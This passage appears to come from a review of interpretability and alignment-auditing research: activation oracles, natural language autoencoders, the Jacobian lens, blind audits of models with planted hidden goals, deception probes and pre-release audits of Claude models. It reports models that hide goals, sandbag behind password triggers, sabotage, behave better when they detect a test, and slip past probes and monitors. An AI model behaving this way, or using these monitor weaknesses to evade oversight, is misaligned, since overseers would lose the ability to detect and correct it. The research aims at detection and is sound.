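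Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Twenty versions of one model each hint at a secret word but never write it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For one of the three kinds of secret they tested, having the model complete a user's message that began "The secret is" worked better than the oracle.

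An oracle might also answer correctly by reconstructing the text from the activation and drawing its own conclusions, which researchers call text inversion. The answer would then contain only what a careful reader could work out from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some existing tests, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the describing model could get from the text alone.

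To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people. They then took activations from a prompt that contained only a name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. The oracle had learned from the original model, which had never seen the biographies. For three open models, it answered about 14 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for an untrained oracle. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it answered 35 percent correctly. The oracle was therefore reading information that wasn't in the text, but it missed most of what the models had learned, since the open models themselves could answer more than 80 percent of such questions.

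Oracles usually give an answer even when they are guessing. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that asking an oracle how confident it was gave no useful signal. Checking whether 20 sampled answers agreed worked better, and having the oracle score each possible answer worked best when the auditor could list them in advance. Agreement is still only a rough guide, because an oracle can repeat the same mistake in all 20 answers.

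The question can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian may answer yes because that seems plausible.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training repeats four steps:

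1. The original model, whose weights stay fixed, processes some text, and the researchers collect activations from one layer.
2. The verbaliser writes descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description back into an activation. The verbaliser's reward is higher the smaller the squared error.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that earned high rewards. At the same time, the reconstructor's weights change to reduce its error.

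For example, if two descriptions of the same activation lead to errors of 0.2 and 0.4, the verbaliser becomes more likely to write descriptions like the first. The researchers measure success with the same formula as r² for the chess probes, where 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting style.

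The two copies could still have used a code hidden in ordinary-looking sentences. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the sentences' meaning.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions became more informative during training, using autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In five kinds of test, they checked whether a reader could use the descriptions to recover known information that the activations could be expected to contain. Scores generally rose for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, for example, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent. The researchers acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably do well on all five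 kinds of test, so these results do not rule out text inversion.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a better comparison. It tested the open model Qwen3-8B on attributes that a text does not state, such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. The model received either the text or descriptions of four to eight activations from that text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request. The activations apparently contained information that the same model could not easily report when it read the text.

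### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to keep representing the user as a non-native English speaker.

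The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is good support for their account, because the examples existed whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

In another case, the model had to solve a problem whose answer was 491 using a calculating tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the model attended to them more strongly than to the tool's result. Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers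 took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The graph doesn't settle whether that interpretation is right.

Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about a starving rabbit, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description at the line break. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers used the difference between them to steer the model. About half the time, the model then ended its line in "mouse" or "house".

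That edit might just have promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions produced a direction that made the model give odd numbers more often than a random direction did. This suggests the descriptions captured something the model used to choose. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

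### Unspoken test awareness

The method's most important use was to look for test awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each. They counted a conversation as test-aware if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was test-aware in more than 5 percent of conversations on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports rates of 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1 percent in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

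Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real use, the measured level of test awareness fell or stayed the same on every test, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. They also steered the model along a direction associated with being tested. On all six tests they tried, measured awareness rose when they steered towards that direction and fell when they steered away from it.

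The comparison with ordinary conversations and the rewritten prompts are weaker evidence than they look, because in both cases the text changes along with the model's presumed belief. A verbaliser that recovered the text and recognised a well-known test would give the same results, and some descriptions did mention SWE-bench by name. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so it shows more clearly that the verbaliser responds to the activation. But steering adds a strong signal about testing, so it doesn't show that the model already believed it was being tested.

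The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test that Sofroniew and colleagues used with an earlier model, the descriptions indicated suspicion of a test less often than Opus 4.6 expressed it in writing. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement did not mention the suspicion. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

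### Finding a planted goal

To find out whether the descriptions help an investigator, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a goal that researchers had deliberately planted through training. Researchers first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores.

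An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the motive behind such habits. It succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the autoencoder but no access to the training data, and in less than 3 percent without the autoencoder, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoder features revealed individual habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but not the reason for them.

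The agent still failed in most attempts, and the autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. The autoencoder gave no benefit when the agent could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, because searching for "reward model" found them almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had chosen a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an investigator of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

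A subtler problem is that the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. An activation about chocolate could have triggered this knowledge. The verbaliser's description would still give an investigator a correct lead, but it wouldn't show that the original model was representing reward models when it added the chocolate.

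*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by using verbalisers trained on ordinary models. It applied one, unchanged, to three versions of the same model, each of which had learned to hint at a different secret word. The verbaliser gave three different readings. Since the prompt and the verbaliser's own knowledge were the same each time, the difference must have come from the activations. This is probably the clearest answer to the worry about text inversion, although it doesn't show that every sentence in a description comes from the activations.

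### Invented details

Many of the sentences in these descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model compare descriptions with the text Opus 4.6 had been reading, and found that general themes were more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, a description gave the correct subject but named a source the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

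Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even though deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a LessWrong post, suggests why training doesn't remove them. About 90 percent of the specific details in its descriptions were false, yet the names among them carried most of the information that the reconstructor used. For example, a description might contain "James is alive" when the text had "Mike is alive", and the wrong name still helps the reconstructor more than no name would.

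The reward depends only on how well the reconstructor can use a description, so a good reconstruction shows that the description distinguishes one activation from others, but not that it is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that developers also judge released autoencoders by the same quantity they trained them to improve.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Part of the problem is that the reconstructor produces only one guess for each description. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and +1 equally often, while another fits 0 three quarters of the time and −2 or +2 equally often the rest of the time. The best single guess for both is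 0, with an average squared error of 1, so both receive the same reward despite containing different information. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, predicts the whole range of activations that would fit a description. In models from three families, it kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

Anyone can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but reading it won't verify a claim about what the model was planning. A low error rate on claims about the text wouldn't guarantee a low error rate on claims about the model's plans.

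### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens does without a second language model, so there is nothing to invent a story. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduced it as an improvement on the logit lens, which skips a network's remaining layers. The Jacobian lens replaces those layers with their average effect:

J = average of (change in the final residual stream) / (small change in the residual stream at the chosen layer)

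The average covers a thousand passages and includes effects on later tokens as well as the current one. J is a table of numbers, which the researchers calculate once for each layer. For any activation h, the lens then gives

word probabilities = softmax( W · norm(J h) )

where norm rescales the list, W contains the model's usual weights for turning its final activations into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

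Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. On average, raising the first by 0.1 changes the final stream by (0.2, 0), and raising the second by 0.1 changes it by (0.1, 0.1), so J = [2 1; 0 1]. If h is (1, 2), then J h is (4, 2). If the first number is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "fly", the lens ranks "spider" first. The logit lens would use (1, 2) directly and rank "fly" first.

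The researchers gave Claude models the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is strong evidence that the models use these directions, because the researchers changed only the intermediate step and predicted the new answer in advance.

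The lens covers only a small part of what a model represents, since the few words active at any moment account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The model also does not always use a word that appears in the lens. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when researchers asked which language a Spanish passage was in, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. The model can also use information that does not appear in the lens. When it continued a passage with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. A harmful habit that had become just as automatic might not appear either.

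The researchers also tried the lens on the model that exploits reward-model biases. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even on unrelated prompts, but never in a comparison model. The logit lens showed neither word. But the researchers already knew what to look for, and an investigator who didn't might have overlooked two words in a list that also included "assistant" and "chat".

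Such lists do not show how the concepts are related, and a concept that takes several tokens to write may appear in pieces or not at all. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* considers the lens a straightforward, low-compute improvement on the logit lens, but notes that it shows a model's variables but not how the model computes them.

The J-lens may not improve on the logit lens for every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that it did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. The Anthropic researchers had studied much larger models and didn't know whether small ones would have the same structure.

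Noise in the average is another possible source of error. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, that groups similar activations at each layer and calculates a separate J for each group. It then combines these using learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. It also traces effects back through the layers differently and filters out spurious words. The result is still one table per layer, so using it takes no more computation. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did.

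## Blind audits of models with planted goals

When investigators examine an ordinary commercial model and find no hidden goal, they can't tell whether there was none or they missed it. A blind audit avoids this problem by having one team train a hidden aim or habit into a model and a second team look for it without being told what it is. If the first team also includes some harmless models, the audit measures false alarms as well as successes.

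The first team knows what it trained the model to do, but not necessarily what the model learned. A model trained to have twenty strange habits might have learned a single goal that explains them all, or only the separate habits. So researchers need to check that the model has the planted goal before anyone starts looking for it.

### Pleasing a flawed reward model

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known blind auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model, the one that adds chocolate to recipes, has a hidden aim of doing whatever reward models score highly, whether or not users want it.

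Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Following the original order, they trained it first on invented documents about reward-model biases, then trained it to exploit those biases and finally to conceal this aim under hostile questioning. Concealment fits the aim because one of the invented biases is that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit such flaws.

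Sheshadri and colleagues left five biases out of the later training to check that their model had learned more than a list of habits. The model trained to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones exploited those five as well, although it had only read about them. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not exploit them, so it is doubtful that this version had the intended goal.

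Marks and colleagues gave the original model to four human teams, and three of them found the planted goal. For their interpretability work, they had a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the invented documents, so it had a good chance of learning features for the ideas the auditors needed to find.

Clues to the model's planted goal also appeared when it wrote in a voice other than the assistant's. Marks and colleagues had it continue a third-person description of an assistant that behaves strangely, starting from the words "the root cause", and 11.4 percent of samples revealed something about reward-model biases. When they had it write the user's next message instead, 1.2 percent did. Neither method worked on the replication after the concealment training.

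The internal tools add more when the auditors cannot search the training data. Natural language autoencoders, for example, helped an AI agent find this aim only when it could not search the invented documents. A goal that arises by accident probably has no documents that state it explicitly, so internal tools might matter more for such goals than they did in this game.

In the replication, an off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder also had a feature that was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, as well as on the invented documents. This is decent evidence that the model had connected these habits internally. But Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the model's aim, and they found the feature using prompts from the model's own training. In the original Llama model, the same feature mostly responds to chemistry and technology,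 so its usual label would not have led a blind investigator to reward models. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

### Automated auditors

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start each attempt with no memory of the last, so researchers can use agents to compare tools over many attempts.

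Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won the reward-model game in 13 percent of attempts. Its main weakness was fixating on its early ideas. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Anthropic reports that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. Because Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, the results may somewhat overstate the agent's ability.

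Because one model is a poor basis for judging a tool, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*, with four versions of each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. Within each half, some models were trained more strongly than others not to confess.

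The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Using chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the target model. With this tool, a second model wrote many different openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside its usual chat format.

The internal tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. The table gives their average effect on the success rate, in percentage points, compared with chat alone.

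| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker concealment training | Stronger concealment training |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | less than 1 | −3.8 |

The gains and losses nearly cancel out. Much of the harm came from a single tool, which steered the target towards honesty. Models steered this way often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3 percent. The published averages imply that the other four tools together added about 3 points, far less than the best behavioural tool added.

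Internal tools did help a lot with some models. One model was quietly hostile to AI regulation. In the version that had learned this from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. However, two of the behavioural tools did slightly better, at 15 of 16.

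Sometimes the tool found a good clue and the agent didn't follow it up. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The poor results for internal tools are therefore partly due to Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

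### Extracting a secret

In a simpler version of the game, the model has a hidden fact instead of a hidden habit. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and the third answered every question as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret.

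The guesser correctly identified the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time when the researchers wrote the start of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also did better than reading the conversation alone, but not as well as starting the reply for the model. When the researchers asked directly for the secret word, none of the methods worked well.

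As a control, Cywiński and colleagues gave the guesser the same kind of internal readings from the original model, which had never learned the secret. These readings mostly didn't help and sometimes misled it, so the useful signal must have come from the secret-keeping model's activations.

Their explanation for the weaker internal results is that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so there may be nothing in the activations to find. Internal tools did better on ordinary requests, where the model had to use the secret to produce its reply. An auditor looking for a hidden goal may have the same problem, because asking a model about its goal may not make the goal appear in its activations.

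### Deliberate underperformance

Tests for dangerous abilities are misleading if a model does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, and the auditors had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the five models hid their abilities. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tests unless the prompt began with a password made of rarely used tokens. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when its instructions described the available tools with the usual four-space indentation. Changing the indentation to two spaces restored its abilities. The other three models were honest. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was an ordinary small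 model padded with extra layers that did nothing.

The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. They estimated a greater than 90 percent chance that each honest model was sandbagging, and recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

The probes had pointed to Cedar, with high scores on many of its tests, and later analysis found that these scores fell when the researchers supplied the password. But the auditors, with some reason, did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. The other team had guessed that double negatives would set off a deception probe, and they did in both Baobab and Oak. Oak's scores were also no higher when it was sandbagging than when it wasn't.

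In a second round, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained Cedar on a single correct answer, and its performance jumped, which revealed that it had been underperforming on purpose. They also correctly cleared Maple, but they changed their correct verdict on Oak to a wrong one, leaving them with two correct out of five. They had not had time to try the training method on the hacking challenges, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The method can also raise an honest model's score. Baobab's rose by 10 points on hard science questions, and the auditors continued to suspect it.

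Auditors do much better when the model isn't hiding anything. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to escape detection, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. One researcher read some of the most suspicious and classified all five models correctly within two hours, using behaviour alone. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the incriminating transcripts were hard to spot among thousands of others.

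### Detectors trained on activations

Researchers can also train a probe to recognise deception wherever it occurs, instead of running an open-ended investigation. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes to catch "sleeper agents", models with a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. The following year, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect the intention to deceive. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest character, showed it simple statements, and trained a probe to tell the two conditions apart. The auditors in the sandbagging game used probes of this type.

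*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes later tests in which such probes often wrongly flagged fiction and role-play, which suggests that they may detect made-up content in general. A probe might also work on one kind of lie and miss another, so *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests omissions, fabrications and exaggerations separately.

The most ambitious attempt so far, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), trains probes on much more varied data. Half of its 163,016 conversations contain a false statement that contradicts information the model should have. In nearly all of these, that information is in the conversation itself. To use the probes, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" after the model's answer, supply the replies "Yes" and "No" in turn, and compare the probe's scores for the two.

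The researchers then tried the probes on eight models with planted goals. They asked each model whether it had a particular hidden goal, sometimes one it had and sometimes one it didn't. Two models can give the same denial when only one of them is lying, so the text alone can't show which one it is.

Hollinsworth and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing would give 50 percent. The probes scored between 90.4 and 99.7 percent on five of the eight models, and 81 and 83 percent on two others that concealed the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues, who made seven of the eight models, had earlier found probes ineffective on this task.

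The researchers also tested a method without a probe, which compared how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" to the follow-up question. Its median score was 91.3 percent, against 90.8 percent for the probe, so the probe may not have been necessary. Both methods also need someone to ask about the right goal. They could confirm an auditor's suspicion, but the investigator in AuditBench often failed to form the right suspicion.

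The eighth model, which was supposed to sandbag on mathematics questions, scored only 63 percent. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that it may not have believed it had the planted goal, in which case its denial was not a lie. When they put an example of its sandbagging into the conversation, the score rose to 93 percent. The explanation is plausible, though researchers could use it to excuse almost any failure of a lie detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues did support it with further tests, including one with activation oracles.

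The probes also worked on lies that nobody had planted for the experiment. Models developed in China sometimes make false statements on politically sensitive subjects, and the probes separated these from truthful answers with scores of at least 98 percent for all but the smallest model. The comparison excluded answers that a judging model rated as neither clearly false nor clearly true, which made the task easier.

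In tests of AI agents with a secret side task, the best probe also caught more of the suspect steps than language-model monitors that read the agent's actions. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of innocent steps, it beat one of these monitors by 25 to 28 percentage points on the largest Qwen model. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues designed the probes to detect false statements, not answers that are true but misleading.

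### How many alarms are real

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent sounds low, but its practical meaning depends on how common deception is. Let p be the share of answers that are deceptive, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of honest answers that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = p·r / ( p·r + (1 − p)·f )

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and the detector flags 94 percent of deceptive answers and 1 percent of honest ones. In a million answers, it would flag 94 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so only about 0.9 percent of the answers it flags would be deceptive. Catching every deceptive answer would raise that share to only about 1 percent. For half the flagged answers to be deceptive, the detector would have to flag fewer than one honest answer in 10,000.

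In an experiment where half the answers are lies, about 99 percent of the same detector's alarms would be real, and it would look excellent. So a good result on a balanced test is little evidence that the detector would work well on a model that rarely lies.

The probe can still be useful. Reviewers who read only the flagged answers would read about 1 percent of the total and see 94 of the 100 lies. They could also run a second probe on the flagged answers. If it had the same accuracy and made unrelated mistakes, about 88 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But two probes may well make the same mistakes. If double negatives set off both, the second would add little.

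### Does a planted goal resemble a natural one?

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that ordinary training might produce by accident, which makes all of these experiments less reassuring. The AuditBench models learned their behaviours through short, narrow training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and fairly readable part of what a model represents. A goal that developed gradually, alongside everything else a model learned, might be much more spread out.

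Cywiński and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in an early draft, where they had trained two of their three kinds of model on little besides the secret. The secret then affected the models' activations in general, and the internal tools worked unrealistically well. They fixed this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Anyone reading a similar result should probably first check whether the models were trained this narrowly.

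In other ways, planted goals may be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models never had to reason their way to it. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might write down its reasons, where an overseer could read them. But it might also adapt to whatever the auditors tried, which Cedar could not do.

Pleasing a reward model is at least a realistic goal. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that a leading open reward model often prefers answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. A model could presumably learn to exploit such flaws during ordinary training, but it would be unlikely to learn about them from thousands of documents describing them.

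A hidden goal may also belong to only one of the characters a model plays. One of the models in *Telling FIBS* steers enterprise customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs but behaves normally with free users. When it denied doing so to enterprise customers, the probe caught 94 percent of the lies with 2 percent false alarms. When it gave the same denial to free users, the probe flagged 2 percent, no more than its false-alarm rate, so an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would find nothing wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier character "believes" its denial.

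The investigators' expectations are also artificial, because they know that someone has probably hidden something. This can make harmless oddities look suspicious. The sandbagging auditors were more than 90 percent sure that Yew was underperforming, but it was a weak model that they had expected to be strong. Someone auditing a commercial model might make the opposite mistake and explain away a real warning sign.

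One way to narrow the gap is to let the bad behaviour develop by a route that could occur in practice. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* recommends this and studies models that become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat for rewards. If the training resembles the real case, the internal representations should roughly resemble those in the real case too. But the researchers then have less control over what the model learns, so they lose some of the certainty about the right answer that made planted goals useful.

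## Investigations of models in use

A developer inspecting a model before release has no planted goal to check its findings against, so it needs other evidence that a worrying finding is real. Anthropic has published several such inspections, some of models it was about to release and others of models that had already broken into other people's systems.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

A system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes what the company believes was the first audit of a leading language model's internals before release. In behavioural tests, the model looked much safer than earlier Claude models. But as training went on, it wrote more often that it was being tested, and models rarely do anything harmful after writing this. Some of the improvement might therefore have come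 from recognising the tests.

The auditors looked for test awareness that the model didn't express. Anthropic couldn't rely on discarding the runs in which the model mentioned a test, because the model might notice a test without mentioning it.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare the final model with a version from early in its assistant training. They gave both versions the same prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. Four sets of prompts were designed to elicit misbehavior. The table gives the ranks of the features that Anthropic highlighted, with a dash for any rank outside the top ten.

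| Feature | Invented temptations | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |

The same top-ten lists also contain features for word fragments and for colons in data files, so a high rank alone is weak evidence. However, the feature for fake content ranked in the top five on all four sets and was not in the top ten for ordinary chat questions. For the invented temptations, the auditors measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests can't have caused them. Still, none of these features specifically means "I am in a test". A model could represent an email as fake without representing why it was given the email.

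The invented temptations closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, which may be how Sonnet 4.5 came to represent them as fake. When testers at the UK AI Security Institute asked it directly, the model was not especially good at recognising tests compared with earlier models. Anthropic thinks the model could already recognise tests near the start of its assistant training, and that further training made this recognition more prominent.

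Another method, logit diff amplification, needs no features. It exaggerates whatever has changed between two models by adjusting the raw score of every possible next token:

amplified score = new + α × (new − old)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one of them begins a remark about being in a test. If the old model's score for that token is 2 lower than its score for the other, the token's probability is 12 percent. If the new model's score for it is only 1 lower, the probability is 27 percent. With α = 1, the amplified scores are equal, so the probability is 50 percent.

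In one scenario, an AI system is $200,000 short of a sales target and will lose its role unless someone alters the records. Claude Sonnet 4 began working on the problem. Sonnet 4.5 listed the pressures it was under, then described the scenario as a test of whether it would manipulate the accounts. The amplified model commented on the scenario's design almost immediately. Amplification also made the model mention tests in some runs where it otherwise would not have, which suggests that its scores already favored mentioning them.

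To find out whether test awareness affected the model's behaviour, the auditors steered the model away from representations connected with that awareness. This should push it towards treating its situation as real. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. Mostly it became more willing to follow harmful instructions or go along with scenarios that led it towards misconduct. It did not typically start pursuing harmful aims of its own.

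Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave more than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4, even with the most damaging suppression the auditors tried. Anthropic concluded that test awareness explained only part of the improvement on some tests.

Suppose (with made-up numbers) that an older model misbehaves in 10 percent of runs, the new model in 2 percent, and the new model with its test awareness suppressed in 6 percent. Suppression then removes half of the 8-point improvement. This calculation assumes that test awareness did not affect the older model's score, although Anthropic expects its other models to have some too. Suppressing it in both models would be a fairer comparison and might make the new model look better. The effect of suppression also varied with the scenario and with the direction the auditors suppressed, so they could not correct the test scores by a fixed amount.

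Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that test awareness was not the main explanation, because the model had also improved on tests that it could not have distinguished from ordinary use. His argument is good for those tests, but it doesn't cover elaborate scenarios like the blackmail emails.

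The audit also found some evidence that the model had really improved. Activations fell for a feature representing mystical and often harmful AI characters, and for another that responds to attempts to make a model play a misaligned AI. No features for deception or secrecy stood out among those whose activations rose, though Anthropic describes these experiments as "far from airtight". It suspects that recognising a test simply makes the model's ethical principles more salient. Even so, a model that behaves well for this reason would behave worse in ordinary use than its test scores suggest.

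### Scanning transcripts during training

In 2026, Anthropic used internal features to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during training. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the model's system card, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from later in training. The system flagged transcripts in which features for concepts such as deception, distress, test awareness or reward hacking (earning rewards by cheating) reached the 99th percentile, then grouped them and filtered them for worrying behaviour. A feature for strategic manipulation led to the discovery of one of the notable episodes.

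A threshold like this flags roughly the highest-scoring 1 percent of cases regardless of how the model behaves, so the number of flags does not measure how common deception is. The system also covers only the concepts that someone thought to include.

Anthropic reports that natural language autoencoders also suggested that Mythos Preview, like Opus 4.6, recognised safety tests more often than it acknowledged.

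### The cybersecurity incidents

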